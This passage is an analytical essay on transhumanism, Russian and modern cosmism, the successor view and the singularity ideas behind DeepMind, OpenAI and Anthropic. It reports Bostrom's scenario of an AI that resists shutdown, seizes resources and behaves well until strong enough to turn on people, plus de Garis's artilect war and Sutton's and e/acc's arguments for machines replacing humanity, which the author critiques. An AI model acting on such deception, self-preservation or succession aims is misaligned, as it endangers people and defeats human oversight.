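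Kurzweil has a weaker answer for software. In 2002 he noted that a speech recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with 100,000 words now cost $50. But he also estimated that programmers' productivity doubles only every six years, while hardware doubles every year. Over 30 years, software productivity would grow 32-fold and hardware a billionfold. If writing the software is the slow part, the growth in hardware doesn't determine when superintelligence will arrive. The neuroscientist David Linden makes a similar objection to Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain, arguing that data from brain scans may grow exponentially while understanding grows only steadily.

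### Moving a mind to a computer

Some transhumanists hope to leave the biological brain behind by uploading their minds to computers. Bostrom describes three steps. A machine scans a brain in fine detail, perhaps by photographing thin slices under a microscope. Software works out the network of neurons from the scan and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer then runs the whole network, and the mind lives in a robot body or a virtual world. A superintelligence could help by inventing the scanners and working out the models. Chalmers suggested in his 2010 paper that a superintelligence might even reconstruct people who had died, using brain scans, recordings and their writings.

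In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a more gradual way to move a mind into a computer. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon measures the outermost layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the real layer and the simulation. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and, if all has gone well, the patient is thinking in the computer.

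Moravec's procedure raises the questions of whether the upload is conscious and whether it is the same person. Chalmers asks what would happen to consciousness if surgeons replaced neurons one at a time with parts that did exactly the same job. If it disappeared, it would either vanish when they replaced one particular neuron or fade while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. He finds both implausible and concludes that the upload would probably be conscious. Sarosiek cites him to support her view that consciousness depends on a living body, but this argument counts against that view. People who hold that biology itself matters can still accept one of the two outcomes, since Chalmers does not show that either is impossible.

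Survival is the harder question, because good arguments lead to opposite answers. Suppose a scanner copies someone's brain without harming it. The copy wakes up in a computer with all the person's memories, but the original is still sitting in the chair, and it seems clear that the person is still the one in the chair. If so, destroying the original during the scan would hardly turn the copy into that person. Now suppose that surgeons replace 1% of the brain with artificial parts every month. Losing 1% does not seem to end anyone's life, so the person should survive every replacement, including the last one after 100 months, when the whole brain is artificial.

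The second argument has the same form as an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain still leaves a heap, but nobody concludes that the last grain is a heap. Survival may also come in degrees. Chalmers leaves the question open, though he thinks gradual uploading is the safer choice.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil is more confident, comparing a mind to a picture file that looks the same on a floppy disk and a flash drive. The comparison supports the claim that a copy would work like the original, but it does not show that the original would survive, because deleting one of two identical files still destroys that file. Someone who copies their mind to avoid death needs the original to survive. Kurzweil expects most people to change gradually, through implants, which would at least avoid having an original and a copy exist at the same time.

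### Transhumanists who expect no sudden break

None of these hopes requires an intelligence explosion. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that transhumanists disagreed about the Singularity, and that some thought AI would probably never cause very sudden and dramatic change. He listed technologies that already existed or seemed likely within decades, such as genetic testing of embryos, drugs that improve memory, and anti-ageing medicine, and thought that together they could transform human life. *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), edited by More and Vita-More, devotes one of its nine parts to the Singularity. Pearce's programme depends more on advanced biology than on a machine that surpasses people at everything.

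Conversely, someone can expect an intelligence explosion without wanting to change human nature. A person who thinks superintelligence will arrive in ten years and kill everyone has accepted Good's argument in full, but may not want to live for centuries or link their brain to a computer.

More expects a gentler Singularity, which he calls a surge. In his dialogue with Kurzweil, he describes a historically short transition to a life without ageing and with far greater intelligence, in which the rate of change never comes near infinity. People could be at different stages at the same time, and he thought they would probably achieve very long lives before superintelligence. His best guess for the surge was around the middle of the century, about five years after Kurzweil's date, and he considered it likely but not inevitable.

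Advising businesses gave More some of his reasons for doubting Kurzweil's curves. Companies had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. He suspected that Kurzweil's equations therefore overstated early progress and might understate the final stage, when practice caught up with technology. Kurzweil replied that people adopt each new technology faster than the last, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the long-term trends. His reply is better evidence about invention than about use, because a company can take years to change how its staff work after buying a new system.

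The computer scientist Hal Finney saw a danger in the same gap. In a mailing-list debate (Finney and Hanson, 1998), he suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, and that the resulting "social shear" between people rushing ahead and people holding back might end in catastrophe. A surge is therefore not automatically safer than a sudden break, although it gives people more time to respond.

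Max More also worried that people who believed in a sudden Singularity would treat it as a form of salvation that other people's work would deliver. He already saw advocates of life extension who neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time, and he called such people "Passive Singularitarians". Kurzweil also disliked passivity, but he wondered whether humans had acquired their longing for salvation in order to anticipate the Singularity. More answered that this would make sense only if someone had designed people to have that longing, and he saw no evidence that anyone had.

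Max More still writes about the subject. His 2025 essays in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, include "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity". Others from the movement have become more hopeful. One is the host of Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, who met More through the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s. He used to find the group's timelines unrealistic but says current AI has made him far more optimistic about rapid progress.

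### When the danger outweighs the promise

Other transhumanists put the danger first. Wood, whose Singularity Principles are meant for society as a whole, expects advanced AI to lead either to abundance for everyone or to what *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025) calls "Catastrophic General Intelligence". He thinks a good outcome requires drawing attention to the dangers, but that this is not enough. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, he says the result will depend on transhumanist politics and education as well as on technology.

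Bostrom made the most influential case for caution in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that most goals, even one as trivial as making paperclips, would give a machine reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. It might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong enough. He compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. He still wanted people to build superintelligence, but only after they had learned to control it.

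Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that every delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible future lives. But extinction would lose all of them, so anyone who values those lives should care far more about safety than speed. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive, leaving future generations aside. From their standpoint, it argues, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because ageing will kill nearly all of them. Suppose that they have about 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years, roughly what they could expect if they kept the death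 rate of healthy young adults. Building it would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%.

That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The choice between building it now and building it next year is much closer. At the death rate given earlier, an extra year of safety research is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom's models allow for such progress in safety, and under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

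The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. Reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years if future people count, but only about a year and a half if just the people alive today do.

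## What cosmists want from superintelligence

Transhumanists mostly value superintelligence for what it could do for people. Many modern cosmists also value the machine minds themselves, and some would accept a future without humans. The word "cosmism" covers three loosely related sets of ideas. Nikolai Fedorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, working in Russia in the decades around 1900, hoped to conquer death and settle space. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicts a war over whether to build godlike machines. His friend and colleague Ben Goertzel offers a philosophy of life for a time when such machines exist.

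### Fedorov and the raising of the dead

Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian who believed that humanity should devote itself to one "common task", using science to bring back to life everyone who had ever died. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, describe this as a duty that the living owe to the dead. Fedorov was a Christian, but he did not want people to wait for God to act. Dobieszewski explains that Fedorov distinguished between two similar Russian words, *voskresenie* (the resurrection that God brings about) and *voskreshenie* (the raising of the dead by God through human work).

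According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, his reasoning began with love: he thought that one citizen or comrade can replace another, but nobody can replace a person one loves. He thought a memory could not replace the dead either, so anyone who truly loves their ancestors has to want them back. He rejected any salvation that left some people out, and thought the living could not become immortal unless they also raised the dead. He wanted scientists, who had the necessary knowledge, to become a temporary task force to do this.

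Young (2012) explains in *Four short links intergalactic zombie agriculture* that Fedorov's plan included space travel, first to find elements that would help the science of resurrection and later to house the resurrected on other planets. In a letter reprinted in Fedorov's *What was man created for?* (1990), a friend of Fedorov's wrote that the plan was less crazy than it sounded, but that he had never shared Fedorov's views.

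### Tsiolkovsky and perfected beings

Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga, is now considered the father, or even grandfather, of Soviet space travel (Hagemeister, 2021, *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*). He believed that settling space would perfect the human race and make it immortal and carefree. He also believed that atoms have a kind of life.

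Tsiolkovsky's idea of perfection had a brutal side. In *The Philosophy of Russian Cosmism*, which compares cosmism with transhumanism, the politics student Arseny Krasnikov (2022) finds elitist passages in Tsiolkovsky's work that go as far as proposing to exterminate forms of life that are not rational enough. Fedorov wanted to save everyone who had ever lived. Both men wanted people to settle space, but they disagreed about the value of an individual life.

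Neither had a theory of machine superintelligence. Both died before anyone had built an electronic computer, and they expected humans or their improved descendants to do the work of raising the dead or reaching the stars. A superintelligence might be useful for these goals, but it was later writers who made that connection.

### De Garis and the artilect war

De Garis did have machines in mind. In 1989 he wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990) about the "ultra intelligent machine", nearly the same term Good used. His own name for it is an artilect, short for artificial intellect. In *The Artilect War*, a later paper summarising his book of the same name, he predicts that the question of whether to build artilects will dominate world politics this century and lead to a war that kills billions.

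De Garis estimates that the brain processes about 10^16 bits per second. He expected engineers to store one bit on every atom by about 2020, which would let a handheld device process 10^40 bits per second. A machine the size of an asteroid could reach 10^52, or 10^36 times the speed of the brain. Nobody has built anything close to the handheld device, and he acknowledges that supercomputers near the brain's speed were still far from intelligent. His political argument requires only that machines be able to defeat humanity, not that they reach these speeds.

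De Garis expects people to divide into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, even though the machines might later decide to wipe out humanity. They consider human concerns petty in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and see building a higher form of being as humanity's destiny and a kind of scientific religion. Terrans want to stop them, because they think no one has the right to risk everyone else's life. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some hope this will avoid the conflict, but he thinks Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect.

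De Garis expects war because the Terrans can win only before artilects exist, so they have to strike first. He thinks they would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions of people. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves, which gives the Terrans another reason to hurry. He expects the conflict to move from political parties to assassinations and sabotage, and then to an attempted Terran takeover of a world government. He doubts that anyone could stop the research, because robots and artificial brains would by then be the world's largest industry and neither China nor the United States could risk falling behind in military AI.

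The weakest part of De Garis's argument is the projected death toll, which he extrapolates from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50–100 million). If deaths had kept growing at a constant rate from the Napoleonic Wars through the Second World War and beyond, a major war around the year 2000 would have killed about 500 million people, but no war since 1945 has come close to that.

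He also reports that when he asks audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split about evenly, and at most 60 to 40. But voting at a lecture is very different from being willing to kill, and he says most people, including him, feel torn.

The first-strike reasoning is stronger, but it assumes that only violence could stop the Cosmists. MIRI's proposed treaty would serve the Terrans' aim without killing anyone, if governments could enforce it. De Garis himself once imagined a less violent outcome. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) told the Extropians' mailing list about an interview in which de Garis expected the Cosmists to escape from an Earth dominated by Terrans. Moravec had suggested that such a separation would bring temporary stability. That stability might end because the Terrans would still have reason to fear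 that the machines would come back.

### Goertzel's manifesto

Goertzel is much more cheerful in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He is an AI researcher who had been director of research at the Singularity Institute and chairman of Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. He describes cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, and its main values are joy, growth and choice for all sentient beings. He prefers this name to "transhumanism", which puts humanity at the centre, and to "singularitarianism", because most of his points would still apply if technology changed the world gradually.

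The book opens with ten convictions. Goertzel adapted them from a list by the futurist Giulio Prisco, who had written it for a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers. In short, they are:

1. Humans will merge with technology, although some will choose to remain human.
2. People will build sentient AI and learn to upload minds, and some uploads will merge with one another and with AIs.
3. Intelligent life from Earth will spread to the stars and merge with other species there.
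4. Sentient beings will be able to live in virtual worlds.
5. Engineers will learn to manipulate space and time.
6. Science will achieve most of what religions promise, including the resurrection of the dead.
7. Intelligent life will become the main influence on how the universe develops.
8. Scarcity will shrink drastically, and new rules will stop minds from multiplying until they exhaust the available resources.
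9. New ethical systems will spread joy, growth and freedom.
10. All this will greatly improve the experience of humans and their successors.

Prisco explained that "will" expresses an intention and does not mean that any of this is inevitable. The seventh conviction resembles Kurzweil's last epoch, but Kurzweil presents his epoch as the next stage of a historical trend. Goertzel also relied heavily on determination. In 2007, he gave a talk called "A Positive Singularity in Ten Years – If We Really, Really Try", and in 2010 he still thought ten years would very probably be enough if a significant part of humanity passionately wanted it. He cited the Manhattan Project, whose highly motivated scientists worked quickly. But that project shows the value of motivation when people already understand the basic science, and Goertzel admits that AI researchers did not yet know the best path to AGI.

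### What Goertzel thinks AGI is for

Goertzel expects AGI to help with disease, death and material scarcity, but he acknowledges that specialised AI systems without general intelligence could probably do this fairly well. He wants AGI mainly for the AGI's own sake. He thinks helping new minds come into existence is valuable in the same way as helping other people, since those minds would experience joy and growth beyond human capacity.

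He also considers whether people need a benevolent AGI to manage technology before they destroy themselves, since many groups, some of them military, are developing dangerous technologies without coordination. He calls this "AI babysitter" idea an extreme position and presents it as a question. People too unreliable to handle powerful technology would also have to build the babysitter and get its values right, a weakness he doesn't examine here.

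De Garis's Cosmists also want to create higher beings, but they see humanity as a stepping stone, whereas Goertzel wants people to be able to advance too. He expects most humans to choose to become something greater, at their own pace, and thinks the rest should be free to remain as they are. He admits that he can't guarantee their welfare for ever. He thinks the most anyone could come close to guaranteeing is a peaceful ascent for people who want to leave the human condition slowly.

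Goertzel devotes a chapter to whether cosmism advocates human extinction. He answers that abolishing humans by force would violate the value of choice. But if he had to choose, he would prefer a joyful, growing world without humans to a static, depressing, fascist world run by them, though he considers that choice extremely unlikely ever to arise. Asked whether he would continue his work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he replied that such a path was probably not the best and that researchers could find a better one.

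This reply avoids the question, because a better path may exist but a researcher might not find it before a competitor finishes the dangerous one. He answers more fully elsewhere, saying that nobody yet understands the risks of building a "god" well enough to know whether to do it, and asking for serious study instead of a rash attempt. This caution is hard to reconcile with the chapter on superhuman AI, where he writes "Bring it on!", although even there he says that people should first design the AI with proper values.

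Prisco treats de Garis's war in a similar way. He can't rule out violence between people who want growth and people who want to preserve humanity as it is, but he expects technology to make the dispute obsolete. He also cites Kurzweil's reply that such a war would be short because the supporters of advanced technology would have far better weapons. Terrans who believed this would have more reason to attack early. IEET's *Transhumanism's Dark Side* criticises Prisco for being similarly optimistic about how the two sides might live together, and argues that transhumanists rely too much on a doubtful idea of moral progress.

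### How real the Russian lineage is

Goertzel's modern cosmism shares its name with Fedorov's, but his ideas about AI show little sign of coming from the Russian cosmists. He says he chose the word "basically for lack of a better one". His book covers its history in two pages, with quotations from Wikipedia, and he says he is largely ignoring the details of how earlier writers used it. He did have a personal link to Soviet science through the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, to whom he dedicated the book. The two worked together in New Jersey and talked about AI and immortality. Goertzel considered Turchin a cosmist in attitude, but they never explicitly discussed cosmism.

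Goertzel dates the word "cosmism" to the Russian cosmists of the mid-1800s, while Prisco (2010) says in *Book Review* that Tsiolkovsky and others introduced it around 1900. Both dates probably make the movement seem older than it is. According to Filosofia's *Cosmism*, cosmism became an influential trend in Russian philosophy in the 1970s and 1980s, decades after Tsiolkovsky died. In *Freeze Die Come to Life*, the anthropologist Bernstein likewise describes Fedorov as the founder of a tradition that only later became known as Russian cosmism.

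Some historians doubt that Russian cosmism was a single tradition. Hagemeister calls it a typical example of the "invention of tradition", in which later writers collect unrelated projects under one name. Ilya Aleksandrov, in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, finds Hagemeister's account too political, objecting that the leading cosmists had no common programme and often held opposite political views. His objection is a fair reply to anyone who treats cosmism as a political movement, but it also makes it harder to see what united the cosmists.

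The connection between Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky is better documented. Cosmos e Contexto's *O cosmismo russo* reports that they often met at a Moscow library between 1873 and 1876, when Tsiolkovsky was a teenager, and that Fedorov helped him with money. The article claims there is much evidence that Fedorov gave him the idea of space travel, although Tsiolkovsky never said so. It also quotes the historian Asif Siddiqi, who says more cautiously that Fedorov's ideas anticipated Tsiolkovsky's writings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Fedorov his teacher and mentor. However, one of the entry's two authors has an address at Alcor, a company that freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them, so he may be unusually sympathetic to Fedorov's project. The meetings make influence likely, but they do not show what the two men talked about.

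Siddiqi (2016), in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, describes a large and mostly popular literature in which writers claim that cosmism inspired the Soviet space programme and that the Bolsheviks' interest in science had little to do with it. Even if they are right, this would not connect cosmism to AI. Krasnikov notes that the best-known transhumanist texts, including Bostrom's history of the movement, do not name the Russian cosmists as predecessors. Genovese, in *Enchanted Biopolitics*, compares Fedorov's dreams with the projects of American technology investors such as Peter Thiel, but does not claim a direct connection.

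In *Minimalist, Open, Extensible Cosmism*, Prisco (2015) imagines post-biological humans among the stars who bring back the dead, a vision he considers essentially equivalent to religion. This vision is close to Fedorov's hope, but Krasnikov points out that the Russian cosmists usually imagined a perfect final state, such as paradise on Earth, whereas transhumanists expect society to keep changing.

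The Conversation's *Russian cosmism* reports that part of Russia's elite now presents cosmism as a distinctively Russian answer to Western transhumanism. *No Man's Space*, in the art journal e-flux, criticizes Goertzel's book for placing Russian cosmism within "pseudoscientific futurology".

Unlike the more radical modern cosmists, Fedorov thought every person was irreplaceable, so a universe full of happier minds could not make up for the loss of a single ancestor. De Garis's Cosmists would risk everyone alive to create something greater. Critics who count cosmism among the seven ideologies they call TESCREAL mean the modern kind.

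### The successor view

The successor view is that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for machine minds to take humanity's place. Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" in 1988. The best-known defender today is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said people should prepare for succession and not resist it. He repeated the case in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, describing AI as the start of a new age in the universe, in which intelligent beings are designed and understood by their makers instead of merely reproducing. He thought people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

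Others want to set conditions for handing the future to machines. In June 2025, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hosted a symposium in San Francisco on how to build a "worthy successor", a machine mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life.

The argument behind the view runs roughly as follows:

1. What makes a future good is the minds in it and what they experience and achieve, whatever those minds are made of.
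2. Machines could have far more of this than humans.
3. A future with machines and no humans could therefore be better than one with humans and no machines.
4. Human survival is therefore not required for a good future.

The first step is plausible as a claim about equal treatment. If a machine felt the same joy as a person, it would be odd to count its joy for less because the machine ran on silicon. The second step is plausible if machines can have experiences, because they could live longer than people and multiply much faster.

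However, this conclusion is only that a future without humans could be good. A future with both humans and machines could be better still. De Garis puts the number of stars at a trillion trillion, so machines that left the Sun and its planets to humanity would give up one part in 10^24 of what was available. Even someone who cares only about the total amount of value therefore has almost no reason to want humans gone. A defender of replacement has to show that humans and superintelligent machines could not share the universe, or that people could not build the machines without a serious risk of dying out.

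### Consciousness and the people already alive

The second step also depends on whether machines are conscious, which nobody knows. If they feel nothing, a universe full of them might contain no joy. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time supports the view that an upload would be conscious, because it would work the same way as a brain. The argument gives much less reason to think that a machine with a very different design would be conscious, and AI companies are building machines of that kind.

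Goertzel's answer is panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness. If so, machines are aware, but so are stones. Panpsychism therefore does not show whether a particular machine has a rich inner life or almost none, or which designs can feel joy.

Defenders could reply that the possible gain justifies the gamble. Suppose that a machine future is worth ten times as much as a human one if the machines are conscious, and nothing if they are not. Replacing humans would then have the higher expected value if the chance of consciousness were above 10%. If a machine future were worth a million times as much, a chance of just over one in a million would be enough. This reasoning has the same problem as Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough promised reward can justify a gamble however small the chance of receiving it.

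People also don't have to decide now whether to let machines replace them. For someone who cares mainly about the enormous number of possible future minds, Bostrom's calculation in *Astronomical Waste* implies that the loss from waiting is very small compared with the loss of the whole future. People can stay alive, investigate consciousness and still build successors later, but if unconscious machines replace them first, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

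Living people also have interests. A better future for machines does not compensate someone who dies so that it can happen, and most people have not agreed to take the risk. The comparison with children fails here because parents expect their children to outlive them but do not accept being killed by them. De Garis's Terrans make this objection when they call the Cosmists supremely selfish. Goertzel's principle of choice partly answers it by letting anyone remain human. But the principle protects people only if the machines respect it once they are more powerful than humans, and Goertzel admits that no one can predict what they would do.

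Some people would reject the first step and say that a good future has to include humans, or at least beings with recognisably human loves and memories. They can still believe that joy is just as valuable in silicon, in the same way that a person can value their own family more than a happier family of strangers without thinking the strangers' happiness is worth less.

### From what will happen to what ought to happen

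Sutton also argues that succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons in the 2025 interview: humanity has no single government or shared view that could decide how the world should be run, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that either AI or humans enhanced by AI will succeed us.

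Each reason is debatable. Governments that agree on little else have still limited some weapons, so some restraint is possible without global unity. Intelligence also does not automatically bring power, as the most intelligent people rarely run countries. But the gap between humans and superintelligence could be much larger than any gap between people, which weakens the comparison. More importantly, an inevitable outcome is not necessarily a good one. Sutton's own prediction includes enhanced humans, and people who care about humanity's future have a strong reason to prefer them to machines that replace everyone.

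Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, looks for a similar lesson in physics. It began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who first wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He and his co-founders drew on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that under some conditions, matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself so that it absorbs and disperses more of that energy. They saw life, intelligence and economic growth as increasingly effective ways of doing this. They wanted people to further the process by developing AI quickly, and they claimed no special loyalty to biological life. Prisco discussed the movement in a question-and-answer article in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (Prisco and Kazlev, 2024). Many people who use the label mean little more than that they oppose slowing or regulating AI.

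Thermodynamics can't support this programme, because a world that banned superintelligence would obey the laws of physics just as well as one that raced to build it. If growth in energy use were inevitable, it would not need a movement to promote it, and if people can prevent it, they have to decide whether they want it. Dispersing energy is also a poor measure of value. By that measure, the Sun would be roughly 20 trillion times as important as human civilisation, because it gives off that many times as much energy as civilisation uses.

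Accelerationists could answer that they value energy only when intelligent beings put it to good use. That view is much more attractive, but it places the value in the beings and their purposes, and accelerationists would still have to say which beings and which purposes. Evolution cannot settle this, since it has produced parasites as well as kindness. Goertzel is more careful. He says that nobody can prove a system of values correct by science or mathematics, and he offers joy, growth and choice as values that people may adopt or refuse.

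## How the idea reached the companies that build AI

Several people behind DeepMind and OpenAI read the same authors as the singularitarians or went to their conferences, though none of the cosmists founded a leading AI company. Such contact alone is weak evidence of what these people believed, because a speaker at a Singularity conference may have expected an intelligence explosion, feared one or only wanted to meet an investor.

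### The Singularity Summits

The best-documented meeting place was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford University in 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the conference's founders as the institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, the investor who had co-founded PayPal. But Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* reports that Tyler Emerson, who worked at the institute, described the summit at the time as a Stanford event that the institute merely co-sponsored. Emerson also said that Thiel had joined partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him.

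Forbes (2009) reported that Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000, and that over 800 people attended that year's Summit in New York. Thiel's remarks there show belief in a Singularity and very little fear of one. In a panel discussion that The New Atlantis covered, he said that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, his biggest worry was that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. This hope for faster technical progress is closer to Kurzweil's claim than to Good's, because it does not require machines to design their successors.

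Speaking at a Singularity Summit is much weaker evidence. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes the environmentalist Bill McKibben, whose 2006 talk was called "Being good enough", and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 2007 that the Singularity would be "A Period Not An Event".

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Of the three, Legg had the closest intellectual connection to the idea. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), under Marcus Hutter, and the two devised the formal definition of intelligence that Hutter later relied on. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), a blog post and so a weak source, quotes Legg as calling superintelligent AI "something approaching absolute power" and "the number one risk for this century". He clearly feared superintelligence,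 but these quotations do not show whether he expected machines to reach it through an intelligence explosion.

Hassabis went to the 2010 Summit in San Francisco to find money. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Hassabis had found no serious venture capitalists in London and had heard that California had some. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes him walking nervously to the podium to talk about different approaches to building AGI. When he met Thiel, a strong chess player, he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight without mentioning his company, and Thiel invited him to his house the next day to hear more. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) instead places the chess conversation at a party in Thiel's house.

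Thiel invested about $2 million. The magazine 1843 puts it at £1.4 million of the first £2 million, roughly the same amount. Mallaby thinks nobody else would have backed an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. So Thiel's belief mattered, but the meeting shows only that Hassabis knew where to find a wealthy investor who held it.

Later accounts sometimes exaggerate such links. One post is titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, but an investor, apparently Tallinn, replied that his fund had missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn co-founded Skype and was a prominent supporter of research on the dangers of AI.

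Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. DeepMind's founders took the dangers of AI seriously enough to make the sale conditional on Google setting up an AI ethics board.

Hassabis also helped interest Elon Musk in AI. In Mallaby's account, Musk described his plan to settle Mars as insurance in case something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis answered that an AI could build its own rocket and follow him. After a long silence, Musk said that he wanted to do AI too. He later tried to buy the company, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk did not have the computers.

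### OpenAI

Sam Altman published his views before he had an AI company to promote. In early 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Like Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* he recommended, he thought a machine that didn't hate people might still wipe them out while pursuing some other goal.

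Altman (2015) also thought an explosion was possible. In *Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he warned that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", though it might also be so gradual that people barely noticed. He called the growth of machine intelligence a double exponential because human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially and self-improving software would too. But multiplying exponential trends together only produces a faster exponential. If each of two factors doubles every two years, their product doubles every year. Self-improving software could produce a double exponential if its growth rate kept rising, but Altman wrote only that it would improve "at an exponential rate".

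In the second post, Altman asked governments to regulate. He suggested requiring human intervention before each new iteration of self-improving software, and having companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. He wrote that regulation would ideally slow down the "bad guys" and speed up the "good guys", because so much seemed to depend on the first superhuman machine. He mentioned some transhumanist and cosmist hopes, including uploading and a machine that would be a descendant of humanity, but he did not consider a good outcome the default. He thanked several people for reading his drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, and "especially" Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic.

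The posts are good evidence that Altman was afraid, because he had little to gain from them at the time. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through their later lawsuit. They launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit company. Mallaby says they presented it as the more virtuous rival to a profit-making corporation, and he attributes Musk's interest partly to a wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century.

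In *The Merge* (2017), Altman reported that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He wrote that people used to call this the singularity, but that the word implied a single moment, whereas the merge would be gradual and had already begun. As evidence, he said that phones directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt. He thought that the process probably could not be stopped, and that people could either find a way to merge with the machines or serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.

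Altman's merge is a more fearful version of Kurzweil's. He considered merging the best case because he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that the traditional Singularity was a claim about machines improving too fast for anyone to predict the future, while Altman's merge assumes that the machines will want to take people with them. Altman did mention a feedback loop, in which people build more computing power and run AI on it, and the AI works out how to build better chips. But the phones and social media feeds he gave as signs of the merge are not evidence of that loop, because a feed can be addictive without making the next one easier to design.

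### Anthropic

Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large funding round. Anthropic describes its existence as a bet that, although AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave the field to less careful ones. In this account of its own motives, the company fears powerful AI in general, whether or not an intelligence explosion produces it.

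Amodei has rejected the most dramatic version of the Singularity. In an October 2024 essay, he argued that a superior intelligence would not build on itself and transform the world within seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that he prefers the term "the AI exponential" to "singularity".

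### Better us than someone less careful

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with people who considered superintelligence dangerous and decided to work towards it. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely decide how it turns out.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. Our joining would not make the race much more dangerous.

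The possibility of an intelligence explosion is the main reason to accept the second premise. If AI improves slowly, a careful company that finishes a year late can still compete with a careless one, and governments have time to step in. But if machines improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Someone who fears an explosion therefore has a stronger reason to enter the race than someone who expects gradual progress.

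A simple example shows how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose a careless company would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time. At first, all the companies in the race are careless. Then a careful company joins, with a 30% chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But the extra competition may make everyone hurry, and if it raises each company's risk by more than three percentage points, joining does more harm than good. If the newcomer has only a 10% chance of winning, the limit is one percentage point.

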